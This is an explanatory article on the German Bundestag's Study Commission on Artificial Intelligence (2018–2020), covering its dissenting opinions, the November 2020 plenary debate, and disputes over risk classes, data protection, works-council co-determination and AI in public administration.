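# Disputes in the German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2020)

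## How the commission worked and what a dissenting opinion was

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. It had 38 members, 19 from parliament and 19 from outside it. From 2018 to 2020, they studied how AI would affect German society, the economy and the environment, and what lawmakers should do about it. The Bundestag published their final report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020 as Drucksache (printed paper) 19/23700.

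Most of the report is agreed text, but it also contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. A dissenting opinion is a signed text in which some members depart from, or add to, the agreed text of a named chapter. The members argued over how strictly to regulate AI, whether to sort AI systems into risk classes, how freely to use data and what say employees should have. Some of these questions soon came up again at European level. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, the EU law on AI that has been in force since August 2024.

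The Study Commission described AI but never defined it. Members criticised the term as awkward and emotionally charged, according to the English executive summary from the Bundestag (2020). They wrote about learning systems, which people configure at first and which then adjust how they work by training on data. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists, reprint a passage that narrows the subject further, to systems already in use or realistic within a few years. Two years before the release of ChatGPT, the commission's members thought it very unlikely that machines would come near human abilities in the short or medium term.

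### Mandate, members and report

A Study Commission (Enquete-Kommission) advises parliament on a broad question. It can recommend laws but cannot pass them. Outside experts serve as full members throughout, whereas an ordinary committee invites them only for hearings.

The plan for a study commission on AI came from the governing coalition of the CDU/CSU, an alliance of two Christian democratic parties, and the Social Democrats (SPD). Their two parliamentary groups declared in a May 2018 paper that Germany should take the lead in AI innovation, and announced a motion for a commission to examine the technology's potential and challenges. The paper is on the website of the CSU's members in the Bundestag (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). *Berlin Aktuell 26.KW 2018*, a party newsletter (CDU Oberberg, 2018), describes a wider purpose for the commission: answering the technical, legal, political and ethical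 questions that the use of AI raises.

By June two of the four opposition groups, the liberal FDP and the socialist Left, had joined the motion, but the Greens and the right-wing AfD did not sign it. The May title referred to "social responsibility and economic potential", and the June title added social and ecological potential.

The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018, although the executive summary gives the date as 26 June. The minutes of the Bundestag (2018) for 28 June list the motion, Drucksache 19/2978, as item 5 on the agenda, and Bartol (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, an SPD press release from the same day, announced that the Bundestag had taken the decision "today". The earlier date is probably that of the printed motion, since the motion with the next number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in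 der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), on a sister commission for vocational training, has 26 June on its first page.

The commission's mandate was to reach a common understanding of the technology, investigate its present and future effects on different areas of society, and jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. Because the recommendations had to be joint, the members looked for wording that groups from the Left to the AfD could accept, and they needed a place to record views that not all of them shared.

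Daniela Kolbe (SPD) chaired the commission, and Stefan Sauer (CDU/CSU) was her deputy. All six parliamentary groups had members on it. The expert members included researchers, company founders and theologians, and they had links to the parties. In the final debate, the SPD's spokesman, René Röspel, thanked four of them as "our" experts, including Lothar Schröder, who sat on the federal board of the service-sector union ver.di until 2019.

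The commission first met on 27 September 2018 (Röspel 2018, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*). Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups combined. Each of the six project groups wrote a report with its own recommendations. The full commission then gathered the topics common to all of them into a general report.

That history explains the report's layout. Chapter A is the summary, and chapter B describes the mandate and working methods. Chapter C, the body, opens with the general report (C.I), which covers data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and pandemics. The six project group reports follow: business (C.II), the state (C.III), health (C.IV), work, education and research (C.V), mobility (C.VI) and media (C.VII).

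The commission did much of its work in closed sessions, and its first dispute was over this. The Greens wanted every session open to the public. As Lisa Brüßler reported in the parliamentary newspaper *Das Parlament*, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted down their motion, and a Green speaker replied that people would accept the technology only if they trusted the process. Some sessions were partly open. A Bundestag (2020) agenda for 10 February 2020 scheduled about two hours in public on bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms, with a talk by the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. An online platform for citizens followed in spring 2020. By then the commission was moving to video conferences because of the pandemic, and it had to drop its planned focus groups.

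### Reading a dissenting opinion

A dissenting opinion (Sondervotum) applies to a particular part of the report, and its label follows a set form that begins with the chapter. Three of these labels appear in footnotes to the Bundestag's executive summary. One lists two chapters, chapter 1 of the summary ("Data") and chapter 5.7 of the general report ("AI and Law – Recommendations for Action"), because the summary repeats recommendations from the general report and the signatories objected in both places.

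Eight members of the Bundestag signed the dissenting opinion on data: Marc Biadacz, Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer, Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer, Claudia Schmidtke, Andreas Steier and Nadine Schön. All eight sat for the CDU/CSU, which is how a reader can tell whose opinion it is. Six expert members signed with them. The same eight politicians signed another dissenting opinion, on chapter 6 of the summary ("People and Society") and chapter 4.2.6 of the media report, but only four experts joined them there: Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Antonio Krüger and Sebastian Wieczorek. Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, who had signed the opinion on data, did not sign this one. They may have disagreed with it or simply stayed out of it. "The CDU/CSU's dissent" is therefore shorthand for a list of people that changed from one chapter to another.

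The third label lists Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti of the Left, with the expert member Florian Butollo, as dissenting from chapter 4 of the summary ("Business and Work"). A label shows who signed a dissent and which part of the text they objected to, but not what they argued.

A member could sign dissenting opinions on several chapters and still approve the whole report when the groups voted on it inside the commission. The FDP did so, while the Left dissented and then abstained. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), Durz said in the plenary debate that it was "completely fine" that the Left had used dissenting opinions in many places, but could not understand why the group had failed to approve the report afterwards.

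Peter Felser of the AfD told the Bundestag that his group had approved the report and attached several "Zusatzvoten", or supplementary opinions. He most likely meant dissenting opinions ("Sondervoten"). Schröder and Röspel count only dissenting opinions and replies, and Sauer, speaking later in the same debate, classed the AfD's contributions as dissenting opinions. Felser's word is friendlier because it suggests an addition to a text one accepts rather than a departure from it.

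A reply (Replik) is a signed answer to a dissenting opinion, published in the report like the dissent itself. The report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies, so open rebuttal was rare.

Before the final report, members could disagree more anonymously. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), an interim summary from the project group on business, notes in a footnote that an unnamed minority thought public support should go only to AI that serves the common good, not to AI as such. A dissenting opinion, by contrast, made its authors answerable for their position.

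All six groups, including the two in government, used dissenting opinions, though not equally. Sauer complained that these opinions filled more than 90 pages, compared with some 500 pages that the commission had drafted together, and blamed the Left and the AfD for much of this. The 71 opinions averaged little more than a page each, so most can hardly be rival reports. Sauer was also a political opponent of both groups, and Sauer's own group signed two of the three dissenting opinions noted in the executive summary. Mario Brandenburg said the FDP had deliberately used dissenting opinions sparingly, because it made no sense to look for a compromise for two years and then write a treatise on how much better one would have done it all.

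### The debate of 5 November 2020

The Bundestag debated the report on a Thursday morning, in a session scheduled for an hour with 15 speakers. No parliamentary group had tabled a motion, so there was nothing to vote on. The President of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble, closed the debate by saying that the groups had already voted in the commission and that the house had taken note of the report.

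The governing coalition partners, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, both welcomed the report but emphasized different things. Schön, for the CDU/CSU, called it a good basis and source of ideas for later policy. Her group wanted an approach that started from the opportunities of AI, with room for experiment and a more open data policy. She acknowledged that the dissenting opinions showed real differences of analysis. Röspel, for the SPD, said AI could improve medicine and save energy, or do the opposite if policymakers failed to guide it. His party therefore wanted stronger co-determination, and regulation where needed.

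Brandenburg said the FDP supported the report, with its more than 230 proposals, and praised the health section in particular. The group would have liked the report to be more optimistic and to attach fewer old social problems to the technology. Brandenburg also mocked the format, saying that after two years of talk about high tech, the commission had produced 800 pages of paper that an AI could not even read. Anna Christmann of the Greens was pleased that the group had won separate chapters on climate and the coronavirus, and a European outlook that Christmann thought more advanced than the government's national AI strategy. The Greens still dissented to demand clear rules for AI in social media.

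The AfD gave two rather different speeches. Felser called the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups and a first step on a long road, and complained that Europe remained a "digital colony" of foreign technology companies. Marc Jongen accepted the agreed ideal of human-centred AI but asked who would define the benefit to society, pointing to China's social credit system and a CDU politician's call to make the German coronavirus app compulsory. The other groups had turned down the AfD's demand for a central AI campus, a "German MIT". Daniela Kluckert of the FDP was unimpressed by the AfD's approval, since the AfD had written nothing in the project group that Kluckert had led.

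Sitte made the most critical speech. She said the majority had followed the logic of international competition and treated the common good as an afterthought, and that conflict had been sharpest in the project groups on work and on business. She also said that risk classes had needed more work, and that the commission had settled for the vague diplomatic word "Ächtung" (outlawing) on autonomous weapons, where the Left wanted an immediate ban. Greens and Brandenburg applauded when she accused the majority of putting off public participation for at least a year and a half.

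The Left's abstention angered the other groups. Kluckert said the Left had refused the compromise after many of its demands had been written into it. Biadacz would have preferred a plain yes or no. Jan Korte suggested from the Left's benches that the CDU/CSU had a trauma about the matter, and Tatti called out that everybody understood by now that the Left had abstained.

Felser's criticism about the lowest common denominator is the most serious charge against the report, and its force does not depend on who made it. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (SPD) conceded part of it, saying that after two years there was a consensus but the groups still held different positions. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, judged that the commission had found no convincing answers on AI in journalism. Parts of the executive summary support the critics. The commission recommended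 examining whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should be a crime. It also recommended that another commission, in the next parliament, consider which platform workers social insurance should cover.

Kolbe, the chair, defended the report by saying that its value lay in the detail. She said some general statements about AI were necessary, but the report became interesting only where it described concrete effects and options. She went through the Bundestag's committees almost one by one to tell them which chapter to read. Health was the best example, since the members had agreed there to an unusual degree and made precise proposals for obtaining more health data. The summary has other recommendations that would commit legislators to specific action, such as statutory limits on the data that parties may use to target political advertising, and regular checks for discrimination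 where the state uses AI to decide on matters such as social benefits. Durz added that the coalition was already acting, with a reform of competition law and a plan to give researchers access to social network data. But the competition reform was a central coalition project in its own right, so it is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

Schröder compared the report more systematically with 21 demands that the union ver.di had made on AI. Schröder judged that the commission agreed fully with 15, partly with four and not at all with two. The full matches include some firm rules, such as that anyone who uses a chatbot must disclose it, but many are principles that few politicians would oppose, such as that AI should make work easier. The commission agreed less where ver.di wanted a new legal entitlement. Schröder rated a right to lifelong training as a partial match and state-funded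 part-time leave for training as no match.

The dissenting opinions also do not cover every dispute. Three of the seven thematic chapters in the executive summary have one attached. The chapter on regulation and government has none, but the members wrote in its agreed text that the idea of sorting AI systems into general risk classes in advance had been controversial. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the government, had recommended this approach.

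## Which AI systems to regulate, and how strictly

Few members of the Study Commission disputed that riskier AI systems should face stricter rules. Members disagreed over whether lawmakers should draw up a scale of risks in advance and whether some systems should need approval before use.

### The agreed text on risk

The members' recommendations on risk are in chapter 4 of the general report. They rest on the point, made in chapter 5 on law, that existing laws already apply to anyone who develops or uses AI. In the passage that Schröder and Röspel (2020) reprint, the members supported this with a long list of laws, from the GDPR and the Civil Code to the Road Traffic Act and the EU's rules on medical devices.

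Existing law may apply to AI without protecting people well. An employer who bought software in 2020 to rank job applicants, for example, already had to obey the General Equal Treatment Act, which forbids discrimination in hiring, and the rules on employees' data. If the software ranked women last, a rejected applicant could go to court. But she would first have to learn that the employer had used software, and then find evidence of what it had done. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (SPD) said in the plenary debate that the dangers of algorithmic systems can be hard to recognise, uncover or prove.

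The members also warned against placing AI under "blanket suspicion" (Pauschalverdacht). Spam filters and spelling correction use AI too, and a law that applied to everything called AI would burden their makers for no benefit. The members concluded that new requirements should be limited to high-risk applications. They said lawmakers should justify any requirement for transparency and traceable results by the system's criticality in the specific case.

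Criticality means the potential of an AI system to do harm in a particular use, so the same image recognition software has low criticality when it sorts holiday photographs and high criticality when it looks for tumours. Under the recommendation, systems below a certain threshold of criticality would face no new duties, and above it the duties would become stricter as criticality rises. The recommendation doesn't list any high-risk uses, however, so anyone applying it would have to decide where the threshold lies.

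Finally, the members wanted the same rules throughout the EU. They said Germany should press for the European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on regulating AI to become a uniform strategy for general and sector-specific risks. They listed certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible instruments. Unlike a voluntary commitment, an approval procedure can keep a product off the market. Listing instruments of such different force together probably made it easier for all the groups to accept the sentence.

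### Five levels or two classes

The Data Ethics Commission had proposed a finer scale in October 2019, with five levels of criticality based on how likely harm was and how severe it would be. It attached consequences to each level.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Duties such as publishing a risk assessment, and checks after the system is in use |
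| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, measures such as continuous supervision through a live data connection |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence (*Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*) followed on 19 February 2020. It proposed only two classes, high-risk applications and all others. An application would normally count as high-risk if it met two conditions: it belonged to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as health care, transport or energy, and the particular use was itself likely to create such risks. Hospital software for scheduling appointments would meet the first condition but usually fail the second. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight,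 and pass an assessment beforehand. All other applications would be subject to existing law and could carry a voluntary label.

The two schemes treat the applicant-ranking software differently. The Data Ethics Commission looked at how much of a decision the software leaves to people, so a small firm whose recruiters read every application before consulting the ranking might be at level 2. A large employer that automatically rejects the bottom half of the list would more plausibly be at level 3, where it could need approval before using the software. If most employers in a trade relied on the same product, one flaw could shut a person out of the whole trade, which would be an argument for level 4.

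These distinctions hardly matter under the White Paper. Recruitment happens in every sector, so the two conditions would not have covered it, but the European Commission made an exception and treated AI in recruitment as always high-risk. The small firm and the large employer would therefore face the same requirements. This approach is easier to apply, because both know at once which rules they must follow. It is also cruder, with a large jump from a voluntary label to the full set of duties.

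The Study Commission's members took the White Paper as the basis for future rules but used the Data Ethics Commission's idea of criticality, without its five levels. In the Bundestag's English summary, they called for uniform European regulation but did not settle how many classes it should have.

### What the parties objected to

The SPD wanted several levels of regulation. Korkmaz-Emre told the Bundestag that her group had submitted a dissenting opinion arguing that lawmakers should first consider the risk an application poses to individuals and society, and only then define the requirements. She thanked the expert member Jan Kuhlen and D64, a digital policy association, for their work on it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung*, 2020).

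Her examples were an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon, which nobody would want to treat alike. To avoid hasty rules, she proposed working out the right level of risk step by step, on the condition that anyone who uses an algorithmic system must disclose it. This condition does not fit easily with the agreed text. If only high-risk applications carry duties, the user of a supposedly harmless system does not have to disclose it, and the authorities may never learn that someone has misjudged the risk. The employer with the ranking software, for example, could decide that the software was only an aid to its recruiters. A modest duty of disclosure for all users would solve the problem, but it would also apply to many harmless systems.

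Nadine Schön said the CDU/CSU group wanted regulation to focus on the specific context of use, without very fine distinctions between risk classes. She presented this as the group's proposal within the commission, though she expressly linked only its data policy to a dissenting opinion. Stefan Sauer, also of the CDU/CSU, said overregulation could weaken competitiveness.

The two coalition partners were closer than their speeches suggest. The Data Ethics Commission's levels also depend on the context of use, so both sides would treat a tumour detector differently from a photo album. They disagreed over whether one general scale should cover all sectors. Without one, regulation would be left mostly to each sector's own laws, which works well where an approval authority already has the necessary expertise, as with medical devices or cars. A general scale would be most useful in fields like recruitment,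 which have no such authority, and the CDU/CSU's speakers did not explain what they would use there instead.

The FDP opposed regulating AI in advance, and Mario Brandenburg cited this as an example of a question on which the group had filed a dissenting opinion. He argued that people become competent to judge a technology only by using it, and that AI was not yet common enough in Germany for citizens to form their own judgement. He also said that Germany was behind in many areas of AI, and compared calling for early rules to the last runner in a race demanding a speed limit for the others.

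Brandenburg's argument about experience is reasonable for a translation app, which people can try and then delete, but it works much less well for software that others use on them. A job applicant, for example, does not choose the ranking program and gains no experience of it. In the same debate, René Röspel (SPD) took the opposite position. He appealed to the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act against a serious danger before there is full proof of it. He wanted graded risk management, with regulation where it made sense.

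Both men can find support in the report. The members recommended approval procedures, among other instruments, for the EU, and the FDP still approved the report. Ver.di had demanded a binding check for dangers before any use of AI, and Schröder even considered this demand fully met. That seems generous, because the recommendations on risk limit new requirements to high-risk uses.

Petra Sitte of the Left linked regulation to risk as firmly as the SPD did. She told the Bundestag that models for risk classes already existed for sensitive areas such as health, finance and public institutions, and that politicians now had to make decisions. She did not mention any dissent on this point. She also wanted society to retain access to the algorithms so that it could control them politically.

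Anna Christmann justified the Greens' dissent on social media by arguing that AI can determine who sees which information or disinformation. The European Commission's White Paper did not list social media among its examples of high-risk sectors, so a system that selects news for millions of people could have been put in the same class as a spam filter. Korkmaz-Emre thought that such systems could affect the political order.

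The AfD's two speakers did not discuss risk classes. Peter Felser feared that companies or the government would use AI to suppress unwelcome opinions. Preventing this would in practice require some limit on what operators may do with such systems. Marc Jongen wanted fewer bureaucratic hurdles for start-ups, which would tend to mean fewer rules.

Certification caused less disagreement, perhaps because members could support it for different reasons. The chapter on risk presents it as a way to protect people. In the executive summary, members also valued it as a proven way to bring products to market quickly. The project group on business approved of a seal of quality that the German AI association had developed in 2019, provided that it gained a broader basis and more concrete criteria. The group also suggested an international classification of AI products modelled on the energy label for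 electrical appliances. Such a scale would inform buyers without requiring anyone to seek approval, which may be why it was less contentious than risk classes.

In the plenary debate, nobody raised liability or the question of which authority should supervise AI. The members had noted that product liability law already covers products with learning components, and the project group on health dealt with liability in its own field. But the issue deserved more argument, because under the German Product Liability Act as it then stood, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the product had probably not had the defect when it went on the market. The members described AI systems as continually adjusting how they work. If a ranking program learned to disadvantage older applicants only after months of use by a customer, a court would have to decide whether the defect was there from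 the start.

### Data protection

The members agreed to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation that the EU had struck in the GDPR. They wanted to clarify how the law applies to AI, partly through codes of conduct and certification. They also wanted lawmakers to evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and, if necessary, replace them with legislation. None of this was to affect the GDPR's fundamental principles.

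Two of these principles are difficult for AI developers. Purpose limitation means that whoever collects personal data for one purpose may not simply use them for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means that they may process only the data necessary for the purpose. For example, an employer collects CVs to fill particular jobs. If it later wants to train its ranking software on ten years of these CVs, it needs a legal basis for the new purpose and has to explain why it needs so many.

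The eight CDU/CSU politicians and six experts who signed the dissenting opinion on data wanted a policy more open to innovation. Schön called this a move "away from data minimisation towards data care", with data pools and data trustees, who manage access to data on behalf of others. She said this would still protect people's personal rights. The experts included Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP and Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom, but the opinion also had support from outside business, from the media ethicist Alexander Filipović.

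Some months earlier, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion had already argued in *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung*, a position paper of 26 May 2020, that the special value of data lies in their "infinite" reuse. The paper placed data policy in a "contest of systems" with countries such as China. On this view, a rule that ties data to their original purpose, or limits their quantity, wastes most of the data's value.

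The agreed summary also recommends data pools for smaller companies and trust centres for sharing data, so there was little dispute about these. The dissent differed in that it called for replacing data minimisation with care, which would put less emphasis on how much data an organisation holds and more on how it treats them.

Korkmaz-Emre answered in the plenary debate that she had been astonished to read dissenting opinions that proposed removing purpose limitation or data minimisation. She argued that the GDPR protects people, not data, and that the rest of the world had come to recognise it as a European achievement. She did not name a party. Her description matches Schön's words on minimisation, but Schön did not mention purpose limitation, and Korkmaz-Emre spoke of several opinions, so this evidence is not enough to attribute both demands to the CDU/CSU.

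Her party colleague Falko Mohrs supported experimental spaces in which companies could try out AI, but only with a clearly defined purpose, and he mocked the idea that companies could set aside any rules that got in their way. Christmann, for the Greens, treated Europe's data protection standards as an advantage in building trustworthy medical AI, and also called for pools of health data.

The case for the dissent is stronger than these answers suggest. More data can make software fairer. Testing whether ranking software discriminates against immigrants requires knowing which applicants are immigrants, and an employer that collects as little data as possible will not have that information. But "care" is a much vaguer duty than minimisation, and an outsider can hardly tell how carefully a company treats its data. Minimisation also limits the data that a company could lose or misuse. In any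 case, the Bundestag could not have removed the minimisation principle, even by a unanimous vote, because it is part of the GDPR, which is EU law.

### The restriction to weak AI

All these proposals concerned "weak" AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks and lack the general abilities of a human being. The members limited them in this way because they thought machines were very unlikely to approach human abilities in the short or medium term (p. 50). They added that no existing system came close, and that scientists disagreed over how close one could ever come. In the chapter on ethics, they stressed the word "weak" with an exclamation mark and warned readers not to expect too much of metaphors such as "learning" and "judging".

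No speaker objected to this restriction in the debate on 5 November 2020, and Brandenburg reminded the house that AI was still only a tool. The restriction was useful at the time because it kept the commission's 38 members from spending two years on speculative scenarios and directed their attention to harms that were already occurring, such as discrimination.

The forecast that AI would come nowhere near human abilities in the medium term now looks wrong. By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were still weaker at open-ended work whose results are hard to check, so one can argue that they do not match people at everything, but they had clearly come near human abilities, and six years is surely the medium term. There had been some warning in May 2020, five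 months before the commission published its report, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. When Bitkom (2020) welcomed the report, the association's president, Achim Berg, called it a reference work that would have a lasting effect, which was truer of its chapters on data and law than of its account of the technology.

The mistake matters for regulation because criticality depends on how a system is used. In 2020 one could usually say what an AI system was for. If a company sold ranking software to personnel departments, a regulator could rate its criticality before anyone used it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into the same chatbot that was used to write a birthday poem a minute earlier and ask for the ten best candidates. The criticality rises, although the program is unchanged and its developer doesn't know about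 the new use.

Each way of classifying such a model has a serious drawback. If regulators judge models by their most dangerous possible use, almost every general-purpose model is high-risk, which is the blanket suspicion the members wanted to avoid. If they look only at each use, the duties fall on the recruiter's employer, which cannot inspect the training data and may not know that the recruiter used a chatbot. The developer could supply information about the data and the tests, but has no particular use to assess. Some dangers, such as the ability to break into computer systems, are present before anyone has chosen a use for the model. EU legislators eventually gave general-purpose models separate rules in the AI Act, alongside its risk classes for particular uses.

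## Work, co-determination and the state's own use of AI

The project group on work met from October 2019 to June 2020, when few German employees had any experience of AI in their jobs. Its preliminary results, dated 7 September 2020, reported that 6 per cent of companies were using AI and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. The group had to recommend rules for a change that hardly any works council had yet been through. According to Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), the share of companies using AI rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025.

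### What the members agreed on work

The members wanted lawmakers to promote "decent work by design", a phrase modelled on "privacy by design". It means that developers should consider working conditions while they design a system. In the Bundestag's executive summary, the members wrote that machines should take over monotonous or dangerous tasks first, and that workers should still get feedback from other people and feel part of a workforce. The SPD made this its main concern. In its parliamentary group's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), the project group's chair, René Röspel, called the effects on work and employment the central theme.

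The members treated it as an open question whether labour-saving technology makes work easier. Schröder and Röspel reprint a passage citing a 2016 survey by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), in which 55 per cent of respondents said digitalisation had increased their workload. The members also cited a survey in which works councils mainly blamed understaffing, poor management and rising orders, and considered digitalisation a secondary cause.

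The members were similarly cautious about job losses. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but the members doubted whether this would hold for AI, which could take over mental work that machines had not done before. Their examples were credit assessors, lorry drivers and call centre workers. Some occupations could suddenly lose jobs while others ran short of skilled workers. Since there was little evidence either way, the members recommended research and the monitoring of individual industries.

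The members were firmer on personnel decisions. They said that people should continue to make them, and that employers should not feed AI systems data that employees cannot consciously control. The second rule would presumably exclude software that judges applicants by involuntary features of their voice or face. The first rule is easier to evade, because a manager who signs whatever list the software produces has formally made the decision. The public seems to share the members' concern. In a survey they cited, 53 per cent of working people would accept a computer's autonomous decisions in spell-checking, but only 6 per cent would accept them in the pre-selection of job applicants.

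The members hardly discussed social security. They left it to an expert commission in the next parliament, saying that they had run out of time and that most of the problems had little to do with AI specifically. They also recommended examining whether there could be suitable criteria for bringing vulnerable platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, under social insurance.

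The text does include one dispute, over a levy on value added, which would charge companies according to the value they create instead of the wages they pay. In the group's vision of working life in 2030, social insurance draws part of its income from the productivity gains of AI. This is followed by a note that the levy had been controversial in the commission. An insurance company that replaces a hundred clerks with software stops paying contributions for them, although it may earn as much as before. The levy would make up for the lost contributions, but it would also make investing in the software less attractive, including where the company could not find clerks in the first place.

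### Co-determination and systems that keep learning

Employees elect a works council to represent them within a company. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce and use technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. This right is strong but covers only such equipment. Section 75 also requires employers and works councils to protect employees' free development and prevent discrimination, but the members noted that works councils have no effective right to initiate action on these matters.

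The members argued that lawmakers had designed co-determination for machines that stayed the same for years after their introduction. Suppose a call centre and its works council agree in January on software that assigns calls by waiting time and language. By June the software has learned from new data to send the angriest customers to the most patient employees. The company has introduced nothing new, but those employees now have much harder jobs, and the January agreement no longer describes what the software does.

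Section 87 covers the use of equipment as well as its introduction, so the works council could ask to reopen the agreement. But it would first have to notice the change, which is difficult partly because both sides tend to treat the introduction of technology as a single event. It would also need a right that applies to the change, and a right concerning monitoring may not cover a heavier workload.

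The members therefore wanted employees and their representatives to have an effective say from when the employer sets an AI system's goals through to its later development, whether or not the system uses personal data. They also proposed giving works councils influence over the workload that results from AI, a right to initiate training, and easy access to outside experts paid for by the employer or the state. A 2019 ver.di survey supported the emphasis on early involvement. Only 9 per cent of works and staff councils reported full involvement in planning AI and another 23 per cent partial involvement, compared with 23 per cent full and 33 per cent partial involvement in introducing it. However, the respondents were not neutral, and 88 per cent wanted stronger rights.

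The proposal most attractive to employers was probably a framework agreement, under which a company and its works council would settle general questions once, such as who may see the data and how to check for discrimination. A new application that met the agreed principles would then need only a short agreement of its own.

The members did not settle how far co-determination rights should go. They called for an "update" that would develop the balance between employees' rights and property rights, but said its elements still had to be specified. Their analysis of Germany's strengths and weaknesses lists strong co-determination as a strength, because it can create trust, but also as a risk, because it can delay innovation.

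Sitte, Tatti and Butollo dissented for the Left from the chapter "Business and Work". The chapter covers both support for start-ups and co-determination, so its title alone does not show which part they objected to. Tatti and Butollo had worked on the subject as members of the project group on business.

On employees' data, the members set out the existing law at length and recommended little new legislation. Under the GDPR, consent must be voluntary, which it rarely is when an employer asks for it. German law also lets employers and works councils agree on how data is used, within the limits of the GDPR. The members recalled that data protection commissioners and unions had wanted a specific law on employee data since 1984, but wrote only that AI could give such demands new importance. They recommended standards, good examples and an index of data protection at work. The project group on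 health was a little bolder and called for up-to-date protection of employees' data in nursing care. According to a Bundestag paper from the current electoral term, a government think tank is still developing rules on both employee data and platform work.

Parliament acted on part of the advice about works councils. Since June 2021, the Works Council Modernisation Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to argue about whether it needs one. The act also lets councils meet by video, as the members had suggested, but it did not give them a general say over workload.

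The unions remain dissatisfied. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) calls for new, clear rules on co-determination and points to a problem the commission did not foresee. More than half of employees already use AI at work, often through private accounts, and a co-determination right that begins when the employer introduces a system is of little help if employees have brought it in themselves. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a Weizenbaum Institute discussion paper based on surveys of managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025, found that practice had split into cooperative and conflictual forms, and that only a minority of companies had turned productivity gains from AI into job cuts. The worst fears of 2020 had therefore not come true in the companies surveyed.

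### Lothar Schröder's scorecard

Schröder's comparison of the report with 21 ver.di demands is the best available measure of what the unions achieved, but it is the judgement of one member, who had spent two years negotiating the text. He marked each demand green (agreement), yellow (partial agreement) or red (no agreement) without explaining his ratings. The table shows the six demands he did not mark green beside the closest passages in the agreed text.

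| Union demand | Schröder's rating | Closest passage in the agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute work fairly | Partial | A vision for 2030 in which many employees get extra days off as an "AI dividend" |
| Make platform operators pay into social insurance | Partial | Examine criteria for covering vulnerable platform workers |
| A legal right to lifelong training | Partial | A right for works councils to initiate training |
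| A special data protection law for employees | Partial | Standards, good examples and an index |
| State-funded part-time leave for training | None | Training must be accessible to everyone |
| Encourage and protect whistleblowers | None | Employees should report breaches of the law |

In the last row of their list of who should do what about AI at work, the members gave employees the task of whistleblowing, but according to Schröder they did not support the protection that would make it safe.

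Some of the green ratings are doubtful. Schröder counted the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys as met, but the members could only hope for this because they had found too little evidence for a forecast. He also rated a ban on autonomous weapons green, although the members were divided on it. The four yellow and two red ratings are more informative, because nearly all of them concern entitlements that would cost employers or the state money or expose them to claims.

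### Who decides in a public office

The members were stricter with the state than with companies. Citizens cannot switch tax offices the way customers can switch banks. The project group on the state, which published a first summary in December 2019, wanted public bodies to classify the risk of every machine-learning system before deciding how transparent it had to be. The group was able to recommend risk classes here even though general ones had been controversial in the commission.

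The general report contains a legal argument about which decisions a public authority may leave to AI (pp. 76–77), which Schröder and Röspel reprint. It starts from article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, under which people must be able to challenge any act of the state in court. Some laws require an authority to act in a set way, such as granting a benefit, when certain conditions are met. Others give it discretion, which a court can review only if it knows the main reasons for the decision. An authority may therefore use AI for discretionary decisions only if the system reveals these reasons. Older expert systems, which follow fixed rules, can do so, but neural networks and other learning systems could not, at least in 2020. The members concluded that learning systems were therefore unsuitable for such decisions. Full automation was lawful only for decisions without discretion,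 and only where a statute expressly allowed it.

The argument works well when a decision is fully automated, but it is less clear when an official takes part. In a hypothetical case, a caseworker at an employment agency can choose whether to pay for a jobseeker's retraining. A learning system predicts that the course will not lead to a job and recommends against it. The caseworker follows the system's recommendations in 98 cases out of 100, and writes in the rejection letter that the applicant's prospects are poor.

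If the caseworker believes the prospects are poor only because the system rated them as poor, the court still does not know why, even though a human being has formally exercised discretion and given a reason. By the members' own reasoning, the system should not be used in this way. They recognised this problem and noted that no law governed AI that merely supports an official. They argued that the more often officials follow the advice in practice, the more the advice itself burdens the citizen, and the more likely the authority is to need a statute permitting its use. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it.

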